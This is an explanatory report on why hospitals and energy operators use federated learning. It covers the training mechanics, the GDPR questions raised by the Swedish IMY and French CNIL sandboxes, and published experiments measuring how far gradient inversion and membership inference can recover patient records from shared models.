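# Why biomedicine and energy adopt federated learning when data cannot be centralised

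## How federated learning works and what "cannot be centralised" means

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on records that several holders keep separately. Each holder trains the model on its own data and sends back only the result. The more usual approach, called pooling or centralising, is to copy all the records into one place and train the model there.

The name "federated learning" comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Photos and typed messages on phones could improve a photo app or a keyboard, but were too private or too bulky to upload. Hospitals, drug companies and government laboratories have since adopted the method, but they are institutions that hold records about thousands of other people, or data about their own products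 and equipment. Utilities and grid operators are in a similar position. The usual explanation for using federated learning is that the data "cannot be centralised", which may mean that a law forbids it, that negotiations over sharing are slow, or that the holder refuses. Federated learning helps with some of these obstacles more than others.

### One training round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the records. The participants first agree on a design for the model and on an aggregator, which is a server together with the body that runs it. Training then proceeds in rounds:

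1. The aggregator sends the current model to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains that model on its own records, on its own computers, for an agreed amount of work, such as one pass through the data.
3. Each site sends back a model update: its new weights, or the changes to them.
4. The aggregator combines the updates into one shared model, which it sends out at the start of the next round.

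The rounds repeat a fixed number of times or until the model performs well enough, according to *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions. In some systems, the sites exchange updates directly, without an aggregator.

For the combining step, McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, and most later work starts from it:

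$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites, $n_k$ the number of records at site $k$, $n$ the number at all sites together, and $w_k$ the value that a given weight has reached after training at site $k$. Suppose hospital A has 6,000 patients and ends its local training with a weight of 0.50, while hospital B has 2,000 patients and ends with 0.90. The shared weight is

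$$w = \frac{6000}{8000} \times 0.50 + \frac{2000}{8000} \times 0.90 = 0.375 + 0.225 = 0.60$$

A plain average would have been 0.70, which would give each patient at B three times the influence of a patient at A. The aggregator repeats the weighted sum for every parameter in the model, and both hospitals start the next round from the same values.

The formula also has a mathematical justification. At each training step, the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If every site starts from the same weights $w$ and takes exactly one step on all its records, site $k$ ends at $w - \eta g_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_k$ is the site's gradient. In this special case, the weighted average of the sites' weights is $w - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$,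 which is exactly what one step on the pooled records would have produced.

Taking one step per round would require very many rounds, with the whole model crossing the network each time. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each site take many steps before averaging, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. With many local steps, however, the result no longer equals that of pooled training.

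Averaging weights can also fail, because two models may do the same job with quite different weights. The Google team showed this with two small models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. Averaging them produced a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the average made fewer errors on the full set of images than either model alone. This is why the aggregator begins every round by sending all sites the same model.

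### What crosses the institution's boundary

Each institution receives the shared model and the program that trains it. It sends back the update, the number of records (which the formula needs) and usually some figures on how well the model performs. Patient files, scans, meter readings and laboratory results stay on the institution's own machines.

Each update is as large as the model. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes federated training at three US nuclear-security laboratories, which keep access-restricted data at their original site and exchange only model weights. One copy of the largest model tested, which has 70 billion weights, takes about 130 gigabytes, enough to strain the shared computers that combined the copies.

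Even when the records stay where they are, information about them can leak, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from model updates. Two techniques that reduce this risk recur in the cases.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the aggregator see only the sum of the sites' updates, not any individual update. For example, the sites can add random numbers that cancel out in the total. With only two hospitals, this hides little from the participants, because hospital A can calculate B's 0.90 from its own 0.50, the shared 0.60 and the two record counts.

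Differential privacy means adding random noise during training so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. The noise reduces accuracy, and small groups may need more of it because they stand out more, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted when it published guidelines on the technique in 2025. Gary Howarth, a scientist who co-wrote the guidelines, said there was "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

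Sites also need to trust the programs they receive, because outsiders wrote them and they run on the sites' most sensitive records. Kotevska and colleagues favour a system in which reviewers sign programs they have checked and each site decides whose signatures to accept. They reject making every site repeat the whole review, and they reject having all sites rely on one central reviewer.

### A few institutions or many devices

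Federated learning can be cross-device or cross-silo. In the cross-device setting, many phones, watches or other gadgets take part, and each holds only its own user's data. The participants in the cross-silo setting are organisations, usually only a few, that each hold a large amount of data.

Phones and institutions pose different practical problems. McMahan and colleagues planned for phones that would join only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and that could upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. Their aggregator picks a random fraction of the phones each round, because in their experiments adding phones beyond a certain point helped less and less. Institutions know each other by name, can sign contracts and can take part in every round, but Kotevska and colleagues found that waiting for a turn on each laboratory's supercomputer could take up most of the training time. Small hospitals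 may also have slow connections, as phones do. *Multimodal medical diagnosis* (2026), a review of diagnostic AI for poorly resourced health systems, puts typical upload speeds at district hospitals in the kilobits per second.

The two settings also differ in who keeps control of the data. Data that stay on a phone remain with its owner, whereas patient records that stay in a hospital remain with the hospital. Cross-silo federated learning therefore leaves control with the institution, which protects patients less than it sounds. Energy has examples of both settings. Smart meters resemble phones because each serves one household, while grid operators resemble hospitals.

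### Why sites that differ are hard to combine

The aggregator cannot shuffle the records and redistribute them at random, so each site trains on data that differ from other sites' data, and local training pulls the copies of the model in different directions. *Multimodal medical diagnosis* gives differences in imaging equipment, patient populations and rates of disease as reasons why joint training becomes slow and unstable. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (2024), a systematic review, adds missing data and variables that hospitals do not record in a standard way.

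The two hospitals above show how this can move the average away from the best overall value. Suppose the best value of the weight is 0.50 for A's patients and 0.90 for B's, and that the error grows with the square of the distance from the best value, four times as steeply at B as at A. The value that minimises the average error over all 8,000 patients is then about 0.73. Pooled training would reach that value, but federated averaging gives 0.60. More rounds do not help as long as each hospital trains to its own best value, because A will return to 0.50 and B to 0.90 in every round. The remedy is to train less at each site and average more often, but this brings back the communication that averaging was meant to avoid.

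Manjah, Remacle and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, measured the effect on a realistic task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided MIMIC-IV, a database of real US hospital records, among simulated hospitals in two ways, one of which made the hospitals differ more than the other. A perfect score is 1.

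| Training method | Hospitals differ more: mean score (worst hospital) | Hospitals differ less: mean score (worst hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 0.762 (0.717) | 0.731 (0.716) |
| Federated averaging | 0.806 (0.757) | 0.842 (0.839) |
| Federated, with part of the model private to each hospital | 0.831 (0.822) | 0.841 (0.836) |
| Pooled records | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Joining the federation beat training alone in both arrangements. Averaging came close to pooling when the hospitals were alike, but fell further behind when they differed, and the worst-off hospital lost the most. Letting each hospital keep part of the model local recovered much of the loss. The hospitals were simulated by splitting one database, so they share coding habits that real ones would not, and I expect the gap between real hospitals to be wider.

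Federated learning can work even when data differ greatly between sites. Kotevska and colleagues used four US supercomputers to jointly train a language model with 7 billion weights on chemistry questions, with a different branch of chemistry at each site. The shared model's error measure fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and it beat every site's own model throughout. Because the comparison was with models that each site trained alone, it gives little indication of how close the shared model came to one trained on pooled data.

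Before training, the sites have to make their records comparable. Two hospitals may both record blood glucose but in different units, or mean different things by "admission". An analyst with pooled data can compare the records directly, but in a federation nobody sees them all. The European Union's TechDispatch lists the loss of such cross-checks among the method's main difficulties. Published remedies also need some caution, because the 2024 review examined 89 papers proposing new federated methods for health data and found systemic problems that compromised many of them.

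### The legal terms

Most of the legal terms in the European cases come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identified indirectly, so a hospital record may still be personal data after the name is removed. A meter reading is also personal data if the supplier can link it to a customer.

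In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing this definition as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, described in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October. White (2026) reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. The outcome matters for federated learning because whether a model update counts as personal data depends on how broadly "identifiable" is defined.

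A controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for that processing. Bodies that make those decisions together are joint controllers and share duties to the people whose data they process. If hospitals A and B jointly decide to build a readmission model and agree on how to train it, they are likely to be joint controllers. A company that handles personal data only on their instructions is a processor.

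Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the controller's legitimate interests where the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, which narrows the choice for many public hospitals.

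Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. A hospital records a blood test to treat a patient, so training a model on the result is a secondary use. The GDPR calls this "further processing" and generally requires the new purpose to be compatible with the original one. It treats scientific research as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards.

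Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, genetic data and several other sensitive categories, with exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care, public health, and scientific research based on EU or national law. Member states may add conditions for health and genetic data, so hospitals in different countries may face different rules. Electricity consumption is not on the Article 9 list, so household readings fall under the ordinary rules unless someone uses them to infer something on the list, such as an illness.

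All of this still applies when the records stay where they are. "Processing" in the GDPR covers almost anything one can do with data, including using them, so a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records is processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The TechDispatch makes the same point about federated systems. Federated learning can avoid a transfer of records between institutions, but each institution must still justify its own use of the data.

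### Three obstacles to pooling

Researchers give different reasons for using federated learning. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) attributes the lack of large central datasets to "cost, privacy, regulatory or other restrictions". *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes medical records as sensitive, regulated and under institutional control. Kotevska and colleagues list data that are proprietary, export-controlled or classified.

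Some data cannot be centralised because the law forbids the holder to hand over the records, whatever contract or safeguards the parties offer. In health, a country with the power to add conditions on genetic data might bar hospitals from sending them to a database abroad. In energy, a government might classify the detailed plans of its transmission network, so that the operator could not lawfully share them with a neighbouring operator. Federated learning gets round such a ban only if the ban does not also cover the model updates and the finished model.

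Far more often, sharing seems to be lawful but slow, expensive or uncertain. The GDPR leaves a route open for research, so Manjah and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that privacy laws such as the GDPR "prevent centralized pooling". *Development and Design of FLKit* (Pirmani, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a toolkit for teams starting federated projects, more accurately calls pooling "practically out of reach" for many research uses under the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A group of hospitals might have a lawful way to build a joint cancer database and still spend years on contracts, ethics approvals and differing national conditions. A network company might be entitled to collect half-hourly readings from homes for forecasting, yet be unsure which legal basis covers the purpose or whether its regulator would agree.

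Federated learning may not require less paperwork than pooling data, despite what its advocates suggest. Pirmani and colleagues note that federated projects also need agreements between institutions, ethics approvals, and rules on who owns and may reuse the model. Kotevska and colleagues, drawing partly on commercial deployments, conclude that contracts and incentives hold up federations more than computing does. A fair test would compare the paperwork a federated project still needs with what pooling the same data would have required.

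The third obstacle is unwillingness, where the holder could lawfully share the data but chooses not to. A drug company may refuse to show rivals the compounds it has tested, because they are the basis of its future products. A grid operator may withhold its fault records for fear of exposing weak points to an attacker or a competitor. The same happens on a smaller scale in research, where Kotevska and colleagues found that what data custodians release depends more on personal relationships than on written policy. According to the TechDispatch, federated learning should reduce such reluctance among large organisations. That can work only if the holder believes that the update reveals much less than the records would.

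The obstacles can overlap. A hospital's lawyers may cite the GDPR when the research director simply wants to keep a valuable dataset, and an outsider will hear only the legal reason. The test for each of the eight cases that follow is therefore which obstacle actually kept the records apart and whether federated learning removed it.

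## Two Swedish hospitals ask their regulator whether model weights disclose patient data

In 2022 two public healthcare providers in western Sweden, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, planned a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They chose federated learning largely because they did not want to give each other access to patient records. Before using any real data, they asked the Swedish data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), whether the law allowed the plan.

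IMY advised the two hospitals in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator helps a project interpret the rules before it starts. About 15 people from IMY, the hospitals and AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, took part, mostly in workshops between September and December 2022. The outcome, IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), is non-binding guidance, and the sandbox did not exempt the hospitals from any rule. The hospitals built and tested the training system but used no real patient data, according to IMY's slides on the pilot, *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023).

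The participants agreed on three questions:

1. Does each hospital have a legal basis for training the model on its own patients' data?
2. Does federated training, as set up here, disclose personal data from one hospital to the other?
3. If it does, is there a legal basis for the disclosure?

### Training on a hospital's own patients

Each hospital needs a legal basis for local training, whether or not the training is federated. In *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research*, a review of 56 publications, Brauneck and colleagues (2023) found that earlier legal writing had concentrated on two bases, consent and legitimate interests. Neither suits a public hospital well. One of the reviewed authors expected that patients would not usually consent, and public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.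 IMY instead chose a task in the public interest as the basis, which does not require the hospitals to ask each patient.

That basis works only if EU or national law lays down the task. IMY therefore turned to Sweden's Patient Data Act, which lists six purposes for which healthcare providers may process personal data. The closest was systematically and continuously developing the quality of the provider's operations.

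It was not obvious that building an AI tool counts as quality work. The lawmakers' notes on the matching duty in Sweden's healthcare act date from the mid-1990s. They describe how hospitals should track infections, unusually long stays, repeat operations and readmissions, but do not mention developing AI. IMY read the notes as describing quality work at the time and argued that the term's meaning can change with technology. It also consulted Socialstyrelsen, the national authority on health and social care, which thought such a tool could fall within quality work if it was likely to lead to better and safer care.

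The hospitals also needed an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data. IMY relied on the exception for providing healthcare, which is available because Swedish law binds health staff to secrecy. It concluded that there "appears" to be a legal basis for each hospital's local training.

The conclusion has two weaknesses. First, EU law requires the national rule behind a public-interest task to be clear, precise and foreseeable for the patient. IMY suggested only that the safeguards in the Patient Data Act and the strong public interest could help meet that standard. A patient who read about "quality development" in the act might well not foresee a prediction model. Second, EU case law links the necessity of processing to data minimisation, the rule that a controller should use no more personal data than it needs. IMY found the training necessary without examining data minimisation,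 so it never tested whether the hospitals could have used fewer variables or fewer patients.

### How one hospital could infer the other's records

Each hospital would train the model on variables such as sex, age and length of stay, and on whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. The model then estimates each patient's probability of readmission.

The hospitals told IMY that local training might leave traces of individual patients in the weights. An attacker would need the shared model and a hospital's own records, and each hospital has both at the end of training. The hospitals estimated that an attack would also take intent, expertise in federated learning and a couple of weeks' work, and would succeed only in some cases.

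IMY described two attacks. In membership inference, Halland would try to find out which patients Sahlgrenska had trained on:

1. Halland feeds the shared model its own heart-failure patients, whom the model has seen in training, and invented patients, whom it has not. It records the probability that the model gives for each.
2. It trains a second model, called a shadow model, to tell the two groups apart from those probabilities.
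3. It runs the shadow model on further invented patients who resemble its own, and notes which ones look like training records.
4. It removes its own patients from the result. Whoever remains probably came from Sahlgrenska.

Suppose the shared model gives a probability of 0.97 for a 67-year-old woman who stayed three days, but about 0.60 for invented women of 66 and 68 with the same length of stay. Such a sharp jump suggests that the model has fitted one real patient too closely. If Halland has no such patient, she was probably Sahlgrenska's. Her presence in the data is sensitive in itself, because every patient in it has heart failure. The method requires the two hospitals' patients to be fairly similar in age and length of stay, since Halland can only make good guesses about patients who resemble its own.

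IMY's second attack was model inversion, a kind of reconstruction attack. The attacker enters a random record into the shared model and changes its values step by step until the predicted probability of readmission is close to 1. According to IMY, the resulting record was then probably part of the training data, but that inference is doubtful. A score near 1 only predicts that such a patient would return, and a good model will give high scores to many combinations of values that no real patient had. The procedure would also miss patients who did not return, because the model should give them low scores. It can expose a real patient only where the model has memorised individuals.

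IMY concluded that it could not rule out the hospitals gaining access to each other's patient data, so exchanging weights could count as disclosure. It based this conclusion on the hospitals' account of what an attacker could do. IMY reported no success rate, and a trial without real patient data could not have shown how much an attacker could recover from a model trained on such data. The experiments in the next section measure how often such attacks succeed.

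Having only two participants increased the privacy risk. If Halland recovered patient data it did not recognise, it would know the data came from Sahlgrenska, whereas in a federation of twenty hospitals it would not know which of the others had treated the patient. Secure aggregation would not have helped, because both attacks start from the shared model, which each hospital must receive to train. IMY suggested other remedies for later study, including a simpler model, less training and differential privacy. It also warned against assuming that "the same conclusion is valid for all forms of federated machine learning".

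### Whether Swedish law allowed the disclosure

If sending weights discloses patient data, the hospitals need a legal basis for sending them, as they would for sending records. IMY thought that a task in the public interest could again serve as the legal basis under the GDPR, but the difficulty was in Swedish law.

IMY read the quality purpose in the Patient Data Act as covering a provider's own operations. Halland could argue that disclosure to Sahlgrenska serves Halland's own operations, because the model may perform well enough only if both hospitals contribute. IMY thought it uncertain whether the quality purpose covers such disclosure, especially because the act's next section deals specifically with disclosure.

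That section permits a provider to pass on personal data where another law provides for it. Under Sweden's Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act, a public authority must give another authority information on request unless it is secret. Both providers are public authorities, but patient data are generally secret, and lifting the secrecy requires a specific legal provision. IMY did not assess whether any such provision applied, or whether the receiving hospital would have a legal basis for processing the other's patient data.

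The law banned pooling the records, with possible exceptions, and federated learning did not clearly remove that obstacle even though it left the records in place. If the weights reveal patient data, the secrecy rule applies to them as it does to the records; otherwise the hospitals may exchange them freely. The hospitals therefore needed evidence about what their particular model would reveal, which the pilot did not produce.

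IMY and the participants chose from the start not to address other questions: who would be the controller for the central server, whether the hospitals would be joint controllers for it, how to inform patients, and whether the plan respected data minimisation.

The partner organisation AI Sweden's account of the project, *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, ends with the publication of IMY's findings in early 2023 and mentions no later training on real patient data. Two of the questions were still open in Sweden two years later. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new sandbox for the Health Data Bank, a planned Swedish platform that would send analysis tasks to the places where health data are already held. The sandbox was meant to establish who is the controller in such a system and whether the combined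 results are anonymous.

### The French pilot

The French data protection authority, CNIL, ran a similar sandbox for digital health. One project came from Lille University Hospital and Magnet, a team at the French computing research institute Inria. CNIL's *Digital health and EdTech* (2023) describes it as federated learning between several health data warehouses, which are databases of care records that hospitals build for reuse. It was one of four projects CNIL chose from 60 applications, according to the news site ActuIA.

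CNIL offered the four projects repeated contact with its lawyers and engineers, practical advice and an audit of what they built. Like IMY, it did not waive any rules. It also kept its inspectors away from the projects during the trial and from the files afterwards, so that a hospital could describe a weakness without prompting an investigation. CNIL published its recommendations, in French, in July 2023.

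Aurélien Bellet researches federated learning and works with the university hospitals in Lille, Caen, Amiens and Rouen. His team also works with CNIL. In the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection*, he takes a similar view to IMY's, calling federated learning part of the solution but "often not enough to guarantee data confidentiality". CNIL has since published a general method for deciding whether a model contains personal data, which goes well beyond what IMY could offer in 2023.

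### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if weights are anonymous, hospitals can exchange them without needing a legal basis, and anyone can reuse the finished model. When IMY took up the Swedish case, lawyers disagreed on whether weights are anonymous. Brauneck and colleagues found that some considered a site's update anonymous, because training removes the link to individuals and the aggregator never sees the records. Others considered it personal data unless the sites add protection against leaks.

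Most discussion concerned what a site sends to the aggregator. Several authors considered the finished shared model anonymous. Brauneck and colleagues described shared models as "likely" personal data in their review's summary but said in the discussion that this was uncertain. The review covered literature up to early 2022, and only 6 of its 56 publications directly linked the law to the technology. IMY's analysis stands out from this literature because both of its attacks use the shared model.

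The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gave a common answer in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify those people from its weights or extract their data by querying it. Authorities must decide case by case.

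The heart-failure model falls into the second group, since the hospitals wanted predictions about future patients. The Board's test depends on how likely an attack is to succeed using means that someone is reasonably likely to use, whereas IMY had asked something closer to whether disclosure was possible. A model could fail IMY's test and pass the Board's if the attacks almost never worked. But an attack would take one expert only a couple of weeks, so the effort required would not by itself make one unlikely.

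The law may discourage an attacker more than the cost does. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or the effort is disproportionate. Halland could argue that its staff have no lawful way to identify Sahlgrenska's patients. CNIL's January 2026 guide, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, leaves limited room for that argument. CNIL wants developers to consider people who gain unauthorised access to the model, and it treats contracts and legal promises as an addition to technical protection, not a replacement.

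CNIL lists warning signs that a model may have memorised data about people. The table compares some of them with what IMY reported about the Swedish plan.

| CNIL's warning sign | The heart-failure model |
|---|---|
| Names, faces or exact dates of birth in the training data | IMY's examples of variables are sex, age and length of stay |
| Rare or unusual people, whom a model tends to memorise first | Likely, since some patients are very young or stay very long |
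| Many weights for the amount of data | IMY gave no figures |
| Training that fits the data too closely | The hospitals planned to monitor and limit the training |
| No differential privacy or similar guarantee | IMY left differential privacy for later study |

The absence of warning signs does not prove that a model is safe. In most cases CNIL expects the developer to attack its own model, first with easy methods and then with harder ones, and to keep the results for the authorities. Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. The Swedish hospitals could have run these tests only on a model trained on real patient data, and that training would itself have needed a legal basis. IMY's positive answer on local training would plausibly let each hospital train and test a model alone before exchanging anything.

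Some of CNIL's checks are harder to do in a federation. CNIL recommends removing duplicate records, because a model is more likely to memorise someone who appears several times. A patient treated in both Halland and Gothenburg would appear once in each hospital's data, and neither hospital could detect the duplicate. Each hospital can look for unusual patients in its own data, but it cannot tell who is unusual in the combined data. The hospitals could use cryptography to compare their patient lists without revealing them, but they would then have another system to agree on and run.

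CNIL also applies the method to energy data. In one example, a developer trains a neural network on the electricity consumption of several homes to recognise which appliances they use. If only a few of those homes have a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about them than about homes outside the training data that also have it. Someone could use the difference to work out which homes supplied the data. A utility therefore cannot assume that a model is anonymous just because meter readings are less sensitive than medical records.

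If a model is not anonymous, everyone who handles it has duties under the GDPR, including a hospital that joins later or a company that builds the model into a product. CNIL accepts that a developer can limit these duties by putting the model inside a system that prevents people from extracting personal data. If attacks on the whole system fail, the GDPR may not apply to its use. This could work for a finished prediction tool that doctors query, but not for ordinary federated training, in which every site needs the weights.

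The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection authority take the same case-by-case approach to federated learning in their TechDispatch. They warn controllers against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, and ask them to settle the question when they design the system. They are less worried about updates than IMY's conclusion might suggest, because they consider recovering training data from updates complicated, possible for only a fraction of the records and perhaps impossible in most cases. Federated learning can therefore count in a project's favour when a controller weighs whether the risk to patients is proportionate, even if the updates remain personal data.

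Opinions differ on whether a shared result is anonymous even when it is a statistic rather than a model. Jacquemin (2025), a guest author for a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, writes that people usually consider the combined results of federated analyses anonymous, while the GDPR still covers the earlier steps. Anonymity is easier to accept for an average over thousands of patients than for a model with more weights than patients, but Brannvall and colleagues do not assume it even for statistics.

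### Identifiable to whom

IMY quickly concluded that whatever Halland might recover would be personal data because Sahlgrenska's training records are. But a recovered record may show only that a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB has heart failure, and Halland may not know who she is, even though Sahlgrenska does.

The Court of Justice addressed this kind of situation in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

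The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters. But the SRB could identify them, and the Court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position when it collected the data. The SRB therefore had that duty even though Deloitte saw only codes.

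The judgment concerned comments by individual people, each with its own code. Weights mix the influence of thousands of patients, so a court would first have to decide whether they contain information about any one person at all. If they do, the judgment suggests different answers for different holders:

- The hospital that sends an update has the patients' names and records. It is in the SRB's position and may have to tell patients where the update goes, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone.
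- An aggregator without patient records of its own is closest to Deloitte. The update could be anonymous in its hands, provided it has no reasonable way to link the contents to real people.
- The partner hospital has similar patients, medical staff and its own records. If the woman of 67 has also been treated in Halland, Halland could probably identify her.

The judgment therefore helps the aggregator most and the partner hospital least. It would not overturn IMY's conclusion, but IMY would also have to show that Halland could connect a recovered record with a person.

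The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write this relative approach into the GDPR by changing the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The last point goes further than the Court. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court repeated its earlier view that data which identify nobody to their holder can become personal when the holder passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned. In every round, an aggregator similarly receives Sahlgrenska's weights and sends a combination of them to Halland. Under the Court's approach, the aggregator may be handling personal data if Halland can identify patients from that combination, but under the Commission's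 wording it probably would not be.

The wording is unlikely to become law unchanged, because the member states have already rejected it. Unless they and the European Parliament agree on a new text, the existing definition applies as the Court interprets it. Under either definition, the Swedish hospitals would face much the same problem, because each would receive a model trained on the other's patients and could compare it with its own records.

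## Experiments that try to recover training records from a shared model

IMY could not rule out that the Swedish hospitals' model weights would leak patient data, but it had no figures for how often an attack would succeed. Researchers have been collecting such figures since 2019 by training a model on records they already hold, attacking it, and comparing what they recover with the originals. The results range from recovering most of a site's patient table to recovering only noise.

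### Why an update carries information about records

A site calculates its update from its patients' records, and in the simplest case anyone can run the calculation backwards. Take a readmission model that multiplies a patient's age and length of stay by one weight each, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability. For a single patient, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error $e$ times the patient's value $x_j$ for that variable. The gradient for the constant is the error alone. Dividing one by the other returns the patient's value:

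$$\frac{e\,x_j}{e} = x_j$$

Suppose a 67-year-old woman stays in hospital for three days, the model gives her a 0.4 probability of readmission, and she does not return. The error is 0.4, so the gradients are 26.8 for age, 1.2 for length of stay and 0.4 for the constant. Dividing the first two gradients by the third gives back her age, 67, and her length of stay, 3 days.

This method no longer works when the gradients of two patients are added together. Suppose the second patient is 45, stayed ten days and did return, although the model gave him a 0.3 probability of returning. His error is −0.7, and the two patients' gradients add up to −4.7, −5.8 and −0.3. The same division now gives an age of about 16 and a stay of about 19 days, which fits neither patient.

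Large networks rarely allow such a shortcut, so most attackers search for the record instead. They invent a record, use the shared model to compute the update it would have produced, and compare that with the real update. They then adjust the record to bring the two updates closer, and repeat the process thousands of times. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

The search works best when only one record could have produced the update. Sites usually train on a batch, a group of records processed in one step, and many different groups of patients can produce nearly the same combined gradient. Recovery is harder still when a site takes many steps before sending an update, because the weights change at each step and the attacker never sees the intermediate values. It is also harder for an aggregator that receives only the sum of twenty hospitals' updates than for one that receives each update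 separately, because the sum mixes patients from all twenty.

A finished model also leaks more about its patients when there are few of them, because it can memorise them more easily. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on small hospital cohorts are more vulnerable to membership inference than models trained on millions of samples.

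### The first reconstructions, 2019 to 2021

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in 2019 and recovered training images almost pixel for pixel, using simple networks and images at most 64 pixels wide. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to high-resolution photographs. Yin and colleagues then made the recovered pictures more realistic, and Kaissis and colleagues applied Geiping's method to medical images.

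These attackers had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the current batch's averages. The early attacks assumed that those averages stayed fixed, although in ordinary training they change at every step. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) showed that Geiping's attack relied on the strong assumptions that the attacker knew the averages and the label of each image.

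### Medical images

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) let the batch averages change, as they would in a hospital. Nine simulated sites trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in public chest X-rays. Eight sites held 8 to 512 images each and used batches of four or eight, while the ninth held a single image. The attacker was an aggregator that followed the rules but tried to read the updates. It had the current shared model and each site's update and batch averages, and it started from an average chest X-ray from another public collection.

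The attacker recovered a recognisable copy of the ninth site's only image. For the other eight sites, the attacker's results were no closer to the real images than the average X-ray it had started from. Late in training, the recovered pictures looked like plausible chest X-rays, but none matched a patient in the data. Most hospitals would train on more images in larger batches than these sites did, which should make recovery even harder.

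Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker easier conditions. Each update came from one image, the attacker knew the label, and the team chose images that seemed easy to recover. The attack recovered recognisable structure from only one of five modern image networks in their standard form, and adding a second image to that network's batch reduced the result to almost pure noise. A review of the field, *SoK* by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), likewise found that the attacks have inherent limits under practical local training, and that simple processing of the gradients before sending them can be an effective defence.

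Both experiments come from teams with a stake in the answer, because Hatamizadeh's team works at NVIDIA, which publishes federated learning software, and most of Valadi's works at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company in the same business. Valadi and colleagues do acknowledge that many medical-imaging projects use small networks and low-resolution images, like the set-ups they found vulnerable, and that their study left out attackers who have an image generator trained on similar scans.

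The Swedish heart-failure project motivated their work, and they report that the project went no further after IMY's finding. Their experiments address only part of IMY's concern, because the attacks IMY described start from the shared model rather than from a single update, and the hospitals' data were tables.

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from the two kinds of attack on one model, which turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. The data came from 102 patients at five centres, four of which took part in training, and the attacker was again the aggregator. Gradient inversion recovered only the rough shape of the head, even when each update came from a single image slice. The similarity score was 0.16, where 1 means identical.

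Membership inference worked well in Raggio and colleagues' experiment. The attacker takes a scan it already holds, calculates the gradient that the scan would produce, and compares the gradient's direction with each centre's update. A much closer match with one centre suggests that the scan was in that centre's training data. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the attack ranks a scan from the training data above one from outside. It was between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four centres, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

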